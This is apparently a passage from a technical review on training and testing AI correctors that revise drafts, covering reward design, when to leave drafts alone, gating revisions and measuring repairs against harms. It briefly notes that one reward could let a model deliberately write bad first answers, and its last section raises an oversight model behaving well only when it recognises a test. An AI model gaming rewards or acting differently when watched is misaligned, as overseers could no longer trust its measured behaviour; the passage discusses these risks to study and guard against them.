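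SCoRe's first stage failed when Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tried it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Even before this training, the model barely revised its answers. Of its wrong second answers, 93% were nearly identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The penalty meant to keep only the first answer from changing therefore kept the second from changing too, and training collapsed. Training did not collapse when Cho and colleagues first taught the model to give a different second answer.

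Their own method, CoCoS, drops that penalty and uses the reward

R = (r₂ − r₁) + γ × r₁,

where r is now the share of tests that an answer passes and γ is 0.5. If γ were 0, the model could earn more by writing a bad first answer on purpose. A γ of 0.5 weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it. Two perfect answers in a row earn 0.5, while a useless answer followed by a perfect one earns 1. The model did not exploit this, and its first answers improved a great deal in training.

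After training, revision raised the share of right answers from 45.0% to 54.2%, fixing wrong answers on 11.0% of problems and breaking right ones on 1.8%. A separately trained corrector fixed about as many (11.2%) but broke more than three times as many (6.2%). Giving credit for each test passed also worked better than rewarding only a complete pass, which produced right second answers on 51.2% of problems. With partial credit, a revision that goes from passing two tests to passing one loses reward, whereas all-or-nothing scoring gives both versions the same failing score. The gains were smaller on HumanEval, an unfamiliar benchmark, where revision added three points.

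In both studies the same model writes the draft and corrects it. A separate corrector has no control over the draft, so it can't learn to write better first answers instead of learning to correct. For the same reason, SCoRe's bonus would do little for it. With α at 2, the difference in reward between repairing a wrong draft and leaving it wrong is 3 − 0 = 3, and the difference between preserving a right draft and harming it is 1 − (−2) = 3. Both differences would be 1 without the bonus, so the bonus only triples them. A developer who thinks that spoiling a good answer is worse than missing a bad one, or the reverse, has to give the two errors different weights in the reward.

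A separate corrector can still learn to return every draft unchanged. If 950 of 1,000 drafts are right, a corrector that does this gets full reward on those 950 without learning to find a single fault. Supervised training also encourages copying, as *HelpSteer3* reports of its editor.

### Training examples for abstention

To learn when to leave a draft alone, a corrector needs to train on some drafts that it should return unchanged. The training data for FactEdit and MirrorGuard include such drafts. Aligner's copying warm-up has a similar purpose, while edit-wise preference optimisation discourages excessive copying.

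The rewards for code repair would also work for drafts that need no repair. If a draft is already correct, the smallest fix is no change, so the unchanged draft would earn the full 0.1 under Zhu and colleagues' formula. A version that still works but changes 5% of the tokens would earn 0.05. The task can also include the option to change nothing. *PreciseCoder* (2026) uses a refiner that receives buggy code and another model's proposed fix. The refiner is prompted to keep only the changes that the bug requires, or to return the proposal unchanged if it is already a correct minimal fix.

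Adding correct examples can make a model miss faults if those examples differ from the faulty ones in ways unrelated to the fault. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) had this problem in *HaloGuard 2.0* when they trained a guard, a classifier that reads an answer as the upstream model writes it and can stop the answer if it becomes unsafe. A corrector likewise has to judge whether something is wrong before it edits. To reduce false alarms, they relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding similar unsafe ones. False alarms halved, but recall, the share of unsafe answers that the guard catches, fell by 17 points because the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

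They had already found that the guard's verdicts depended little on the answers. They tested it on 332 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. It flagged only the unsafe answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and never only the safe one. A guard that classified the answers with some errors would sometimes flag only the safe one, so this guard was evidently classifying the prompt instead. Its training data made that shortcut easy to learn, because about 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first word.

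Lenin and colleagues then built a second dataset that pairs every safe answer with an unsafe one. Both answer the same prompt in similar words and at similar length, but only the unsafe one gives real help with something harmful. About half of the unsafe answers begin safely and turn harmful later. The same model writes both answers so that a classifier can't learn to tell them apart by recognising the writer. In an early version with different writers, the guard's accuracy on the pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its score on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

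Recall on six benchmarks rose from 70% to 80% and false alarms fell by 38%, but only after the researchers averaged the weights of the original guard and the one trained on the twins. Used alone, the guard trained on the twins was worse than the original. The researchers had also used the guard's mistakes on these benchmarks to design the new examples, so the gains may be smaller on other text.

For a corrector, a matched pair could be two copies of the page on bathroom mould, one with the advice to mix bleach and ammonia and one without it. The corrector should delete that sentence from the first copy and reproduce the second exactly. A model that learned to edit any page about bleach would fail on the second. Researchers who plant errors can get such pairs with little extra work, because they already have the original program or summary and only have to include it as a draft. But planted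 faults can be easier to recognise than real ones, so some of the pairs should come from the upstream model's own mistakes.

### What share of the drafts should be correct?

Matched pairs teach a corrector which differences matter, but they make half of the drafts faulty, and real drafts may be much better than that. The share matters whenever the evidence of a fault is uncertain. Imagine a warning sign, such as an unusually precise date, that appears in 80% of faulty drafts and 10% of correct ones. If half of the drafts are faulty, the chance that a draft with this sign is faulty is

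0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%.

If only 5% are faulty, the chance is

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

A corrector trained on the balanced set would learn to edit whenever it saw the sign. It would then make unnecessary edits when correcting drafts from the better upstream model, because 70% of the drafts it edited for this reason would already have been correct.

Training only on a realistic mixture also has a drawback, because 1,000 drafts would contain just 50 faults to learn from. A sensible compromise is to start with matched pairs and finish on a mixture that resembles the upstream model's output. Grammar experiments by Staruch and colleagues give some support for this order, though they also show that the last stage can make a model too cautious.

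When the upstream model changes, the faults in its drafts change, and so does the right mixture for training the corrector. Kumar and colleagues found that, as training went on, a model trained on a fixed set of first answers got steadily better at correcting answers of that kind but worse at correcting the new answers it wrote. A developer who replaces the upstream model should therefore collect drafts from the new one, measure how many are right, and retrain the corrector on those drafts.

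## Deciding when to leave a draft alone, and checking the decision

Training gives a corrector a general tendency to edit drafts or leave them alone, but a developer still has to decide which drafts it may change and then check whether those decisions are good.

### When a revision is worth the risk

Let a repair count as a gain of 1 and a harm as a loss of c, where c is how bad it is to spoil a right draft compared with leaving a wrong one in place. A revision that does neither counts as 0. The expected gain from revising a draft is then

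P(repair) − c × P(harm),

so the corrector should revise when

P(repair) > c × P(harm).

Suppose an upstream model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 900 are right. One corrector repairs 60 of the wrong drafts and harms 45 of the right ones. A more restrained corrector repairs 45 and harms 9.

| Corrector | Right answers returned | Gain if c = 1 | Gain if c = 3 | Highest c at which it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
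| Less restrained | 915 | +15 | −75 | 1.3 |
| More restrained | 936 | +36 | +18 | 5 |

The more restrained corrector misses 15 repairs but avoids 36 harms. The other is better only if c is below 15/36, or about 0.42. c could be that low for a corrector that fixes dangerous advice, such as mixing bleach and ammonia. For a learner's essay, c is probably above 1, as "The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction" argued.

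The balance also depends on how many drafts are wrong. The less restrained corrector repairs 60% of wrong drafts and harms 5% of right ones, so with c = 1 it breaks even when 7.7% of drafts are wrong. The more restrained one repairs 45% and harms 1%, so it breaks even at 2.2%.

The same rule can give different answers for different tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their own answers without outside help in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. The table gives some of their results as percentages of all questions, along with the highest worthwhile c calculated from those results.

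| Model and task | Repairs | Harms | Highest c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, logical formulas | 14.5 | 0.4 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, multiple-choice reasoning | 15.5 | 9.75 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 10.6 | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 12.75 | 13.25 | 0.96 |

In the first task, the model looks for true and false values that satisfy a formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, which may be why revision did so little harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 should not have revised its multiple-choice answers unless leaving a wrong answer uncorrected was worse than spoiling a right one. In a word game, the same model replaced about 99% of its clues, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs changing.

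### Predicting what a revision will do

These are averages, but a gate has to decide about one draft at a time, before the correction is available. An obvious approach is to estimate whether the draft is wrong. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to solve a problem, check the solution, and try again only if they judge it incorrect. One version of the training also rewards the model when that judgement is right.

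The decision to revise a draft should depend on how likely revision is to repair or harm it, not just on how likely the draft is to be wrong. For example, a draft may be 60% likely to be wrong when the search has found only irrelevant pages. Revision might then have a 1% chance of repairing it and a 5% chance of harming it. Another draft may be only 30% likely to be wrong, but the search has found a page that states the answer, so revision has a 25% chance of repairing it and a 1% chance of harming it. A gate that looks for wrong drafts would send the first to the corrector before the second, even though revision is more likely to harm the first than to repair it.

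In the return-or-revise study, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tested how much this difference matters. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from memory, then revise each answer using five Wikipedia passages found by a search. A larger Llama model judged both versions, and the researchers used its judgments to label each revision a repair, a harm or neither. They then trained a gate on about 135,000 questions to predict this label from the question, the draft and the passages, and tested it on 25,870 others.

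They repeated the experiment with three kinds of search: DPR, which matches questions and passages by meaning; BM25, which matches words; and BM25 followed by a model that reorders the results. All figures are percentages of the test questions.

| Search | Repairs | Harms | Draft right | Always revise | With the gate | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 9.3 | 3.1 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 56.7 |
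| BM25 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 47.4 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| BM25, reordered | 13.4 | 3.1 | 47.4 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

The last column shows the accuracy of a gate that always picks a correct version if there is one. It exceeds the accuracy of always revising by exactly the harm rate, because a gate can improve on always revising only by blocking harmful revisions. The trained gate gained 1.1 to 1.3 points over always revising, which is 36–41% of the possible gain.

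The gate let through 94–96% of the repairs but also 38–46% of the harms. With DPR, it let through about 370 of the 790 harmful revisions. It still raised the ratio of repairs to harms from about 3 to about 6, so revision stayed worthwhile at twice the value of c.

To isolate the effect of the prediction target, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a second gate in the same way to predict only whether the draft was right. The gate that predicted the effect of revision was more accurate by 0.68 points with DPR, 0.23 with BM25 and 0.33 with reordering, but only the DPR difference was statistically significant. Judging the draft alone therefore achieved most of the gain over always revising. The difference in harmful revisions was larger with DPR, where the gate that judged only the draft let through 74% of them, compared with 46% for the gate that predicted the effect of revision. Asking Llama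 whether its draft was right produced a gain of less than 0.1 points.

The passages supplied most of the useful information. When the researchers retrained the gate with the passages hidden, or replaced with passages from another question, its gain fell to about 0.2 points. Without the draft, the gain was about 0.6 points. A gate that reads only the question and the answer, as MemMend's does, can't detect that the evidence is misleading.

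Misleading evidence caused many of the harms. One question asked when the Golden State Warriors won their first NBA championship, and the draft correctly answered 1947. The search found pages about the 2015–2018 teams, so the corrector changed the answer to 2015. Another question asked who wrote the screenplay for *The Terminal*, and passages about *The Terminator* led the corrector to replace the correct name with a wrong one. With DPR, revision harmed 16.5% of correct drafts when none of the passages contained a known correct answer, but only 2.7% when at least three did.

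Applying rates from one set of drafts to another is also risky. With DPR, revision repaired 13% of the wrong drafts and harmed 10% of the right ones on PopQA, a set of questions about less famous subjects. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 78% of the drafts were right, so revision at the PopQA rates would have lowered accuracy by nearly five points. It actually raised accuracy by 4.5 points, because the corrector was better on the questions where its drafts were better. The break-even figures above are therefore only a starting point, and a developer has to measure both rates again on the drafts the corrector will receive.

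A gate also helps less when the corrector already harms few drafts. The gate added less than 0.2 points with GPT-OSS-20B, which harmed only 1.2–1.6% of drafts, compared with 1.2 to 2.7 points with OLMo 3 7B.

### When a fresh answer does better

A corrector can also ignore the draft and answer from the question and the passages. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues generated these fresh answers and trained one model to predict whether the draft, the revision and the fresh answer would each be right. They then varied which of the three answers the model could choose from. The table shows the accuracy with Llama.

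| Search | Always revise | Always fresh | Draft or revision | Draft or fresh | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 53.7 | 49.1 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 56.9 |
| BM25 | 54.6 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| BM25, reordered | 57.8 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 61.1 | 61.0 |

Fresh answers were less accurate than revisions overall, but choosing between the draft and a fresh answer was about two points better than choosing between the draft and a revision, and at least four points better with OLMo. Revisions tend to share the draft's mistakes, so fresh answers were right more often where the draft was wrong. Fresh answers must also have been wrong more often where the draft was right, but in those cases the gate could return the draft.

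Adding revision as a third option did not help. With DPR, the revision was the only right answer to 181 questions, but the gate chose it for few of them. The gate more often replaced a right answer with a wrong revision.

The answers were again only a few words long, so the drafts contained little else to lose. The same model also wrote the drafts, the revisions and the fresh answers. When the models differ, their relative strength matters. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) separated two sources of gain: the draft's content and a stronger model solving the problem again. On multiple-choice questions, most of the gain seemed to come from re-solving, and sending the question straight to the stronger model could beat having it revise a weak draft. Strong drafts, however, helped weak reviewers. A weak corrector therefore has much more to lose by discarding a strong model's draft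 and starting again.

### What a flawed draft is still worth

A draft with a wrong conclusion may contain sound work. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*. They had models solve mathematics problems, kept the correct solutions, and changed one digit of each final answer. The models then reviewed the altered drafts. On problems from MATH-500, a harder set, Qwen3-8B had up to 64 tokens for its review.

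| What Qwen3-8B saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Its working and the altered answer | 84.1% |
| The altered answer alone | 17.1% |
| Only the question | 4.9% |

With up to 512 tokens, the model got 98.8% right from the question alone, so the working mainly saved time. Writing and then reviewing the draft took slightly more tokens in total (308) than a fresh answer (290), but a corrector receives a draft that already exists. The model had already solved these problems, so both the working and a fresh attempt were likely to be good.

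Other drafts made a solvable problem harder. In another experiment by Du and colleagues, the model had to calculate a percentage from a 15-row ledger. The drafts gave the right percentage but at least one wrong total. Qwen3-14B could solve 21 of the 24 ledgers from scratch. When told to take the totals from the ledger again, it returned the right percentage in only 2 of 63 reviews of those 21 ledgers. The other 61 reviews began by copying the draft's totals, and none used more than 40 tokens, so telling a corrector to consult the source evidently doesn't guarantee that it will. When given a general request to check the calculation, the model kept the right percentage in 56 of the 63 reviews.

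A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, preserved 16 of 72 right answers when its review of the ledger was limited to 192 tokens, and all 72 when the limit was 512.

Work on diffusion models gives another reason to discard part of a draft. Like LLaDA-Guard, these models can in principle replace a single mistake and keep the rest. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 77 small Sudoku puzzles that a model had got wrong. The researchers cleared just the incorrect cells and had the model fill them in again, which fixed only 6 puzzles. Clearing some of the reasoning as well fixed 13 at best. When they cleared one incorrect cell, the model still gave the old digit an average probability of 87%, because the surrounding text supported it. Minimal editing would therefore have failed on most of these puzzles even with a perfect error detector.

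DiVR regenerates whole blocks of text. After each block of 32 tokens, a verifier estimates how likely the answer is to be right. If the estimate is too low, the model writes four alternatives to the block, and the system keeps the original unless one of them scores higher. This raised one model's average accuracy across five math and code tests from 35.3% to 43.4%.

Comparing the old and new versions seems to prevent most of the harm from false alarms. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the verifier flagged about 200 of the 906 right answers (22%) at the first block. DiVR fixed 154 wrong answers and raised the total by about 133, so it can have spoiled only about 21 right ones. The return-or-revise gate can't make this comparison because it decides before the revision exists. A developer who is able to generate the revision first should compare the two versions before returning either.

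Average accuracy was slightly higher still, at 44.9%, when the model wrote four complete answers from scratch and the verifier chose one. This method used more computation on most of the tests.

For short answers, the evidence favours choosing between the draft and a fresh answer. The case for keeping a draft is stronger when it contains a lot of sound work or comes from a more capable model. If the draft is a page of advice, a fresh answer would have to reproduce almost everything the draft got right. None of these experiments measured how much correct material is lost this way, because they scored only final answers. If a wrong intermediate result is likely to mislead the corrector, the developer can hide that part and keep the rest.

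### A test for restraint

A test of whether a corrector leaves good work alone could have six steps:

1. Give the corrector drafts that people have checked and found free of errors, and count how many it changes.
2. Plant known errors in copies of those drafts, and add drafts with real errors by the upstream model.
3. Include near misses, meaning right drafts that resemble faulty ones.
4. Report repairs as a share of the wrong drafts and harms as a share of the right ones.
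5. Rank the drafts by the gate's score, and measure accuracy as the corrector revises a growing share of them.
6. Have people review the edits to error-free drafts without telling them which version is the original.

Near misses are easy to construct from the failures above. One would pair the right answer about the Warriors with pages about the wrong decade. Another would be a right answer with faulty working. Du and colleagues found 13 of these among 504 ordinary drafts, and recalculating from the recorded numbers made nine of the answers wrong. For the page on mould, a near miss is a page that mentions bleach and ammonia to warn against mixing them.

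Correctors often change text that has no errors. Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLFEC*, tested models on Chinese professional writing about current affairs, finance, law and medicine. On error-free paragraphs, the systems made 0.15 to 1.15 edits per 100 characters, or about 0.7 to 5.4 needless edits in a paragraph of average length (466 characters). The highest rate came from DeepSeek-V3.2 when it corrected the language first and the facts in a second pass. That rate is higher than the 0.72 edits per 100 characters needed in paragraphs with both language and factual errors. The models often gave "more formal" or "more standard" wording as the reason for their needless changes.

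No single method prevented this. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to list its planned corrections before editing, and a program checked where each one went, its rate fell slightly, from 0.46 with a plain prompt to 0.39. The same method raised Qwen3-235B's rate from 0.34 to 0.87.

Kai and colleagues planted most of the errors in their test because published writing contained too few. They ran three commercial proofreading products on professional text and confirmed an average of only about four errors per 10,000 characters. Their test paragraphs contain about 49. Precision measured on such text will be too optimistic for cleaner drafts. Even the most restrained system made 15 edits per 10,000 error-free characters, so on the professional text, roughly four out of five of its edits would be needless even if it found every confirmed error. (The true share may be somewhat lower, since the products missed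 some errors and the count leaves out punctuation.)

Planted errors can also be easier to fix than real ones. Du and colleagues compared 26 drafts containing a small model's own mistakes with 26 drafts containing planted errors on the same questions. A general review repaired 7 of the real errors and 14 of the planted ones. A review instructed to check the source repaired 16 and 18. The sample is small, but the results support testing on both kinds of error.

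Some test drafts should contain two errors in the same place. In a medical example from Kai and colleagues, the diagnosis "urethritis" is misspelt and also wrong, because the symptoms point to vaginitis. Models often correct the spelling but leave the wrong diagnosis, which then looks more trustworthy.

The gate that decides whether to edit a draft needs testing too, because models disagree widely about what needs correcting. In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) had one model mark the errors in translations of shopping text and another fix them. They then showed 4,031 of the corrected German segments to seven models and asked whether any errors remained. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT OSS 120B flagged 5.1% of the segments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 31.8%, although it had made the corrections itself.

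Models that flagged few segments could still make harmful edits. When the models corrected the segments they had flagged, the average quality score fell for five of the seven. It fell most for GPT OSS 120B, one of the two that flagged the fewest segments. It rose only for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which flagged the most, and the gain was slight. Evaluating these models therefore requires measuring repairs and harms as well as counting flags.

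Accuracy at each revision rate helps a developer choose where to set the gate. Suppose the less restrained corrector from the start of this section has a gate that ranks the 1,000 drafts fairly well.

| Share revised | Repairs | Harms | Right answers | Gain if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 936 | +20 |
| 30% | 54 | 15 | 939 | −21 |
| All | 60 | 45 | 915 | −165 |

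If harms and missed repairs are equally bad, revising 30% of drafts is best, but if a harm is five times as bad, the developer should stop at 10%. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues set their gate to maximize correct answers, which is equivalent to c = 1. Across training runs, the gate sent 30% to 74% of drafts for revision, while its gain in accuracy stayed between 1.0 and 1.5 points. Accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of settings, partly because the corrector often returned the draft unchanged. The revision rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much text a system alters.

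### How many clean drafts are enough?

A corrector that changes none of 300 clean drafts may still have a false-edit rate of about 1%. If the true rate is p and the drafts are independent, the chance of seeing no false edit in n drafts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 drafts this is 0.0099, or just under 1%. (A quick approximation is 3/n.) The more restrained corrector in the worked example harms 1% of right drafts, and it would complete such a test without harming any about 5% of the time. At a million clean drafts a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 needless edits. To lower the bound to 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 clean drafts without a false edit.

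One false edit in 300 drafts raises the bound to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the test drafts resemble those in use and differ from one another. Three hundred variations on ten pages are much weaker evidence, because a corrector that handles one version of a page well will probably handle the others well.

### What the tests miss

A corrector can pass all six steps and later receive a different kind of draft. The return-or-revise gate improved accuracy on PopQA even though its training data contained no PopQA questions, but the same model wrote all the drafts, so this result doesn't show whether the gate works on another model's drafts. When the upstream model changes, the developer should retrain the corrector and repeat the test. Between changes, the developer should keep checking a sample of real drafts.

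The judge misses some harms. When a second model judged the answers in the return-or-revise study, it agreed with the main judge on about 99% of the drafts that had stayed wrong, but on only about 86% of the harms. Its disagreements about harms were mostly over whether the draft had been right. A person who checked 480 pairs of answers agreed with the main judge on more than 90% of the answers. Their labels suggested that revision made TriviaQA answers slightly worse, although the sample was too small to be sure.

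These judges at least had reference answers to compare with. A judge that checks a page of advice only for danger won't detect that the corrector deleted the tip about opening a window. Human reviewers may also miss the deletion if they see only the corrected page, so they need to see both versions.

A corrector may also behave differently on test inputs than on real drafts, even without any intention to deceive. If the same program planted the errors in the training data and the test, the corrector may have learned to recognise that program's work and leave everything else alone. It would look accurate and restrained in the test, but could miss real errors or edit ordinary drafts needlessly. An oversight model whose alignment nobody has verified might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. None of these studies tested for that.

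Developers can make tests harder to recognise by mixing checked drafts into real traffic, in the same format and with the same instructions. They can then compare how often the corrector edits those drafts with how often it edits real drafts that reviewers later find to be clean. A large difference would be a warning. But if the corrector misbehaves on only one draft in 100,000, a sample of a few thousand will probably contain no examples.
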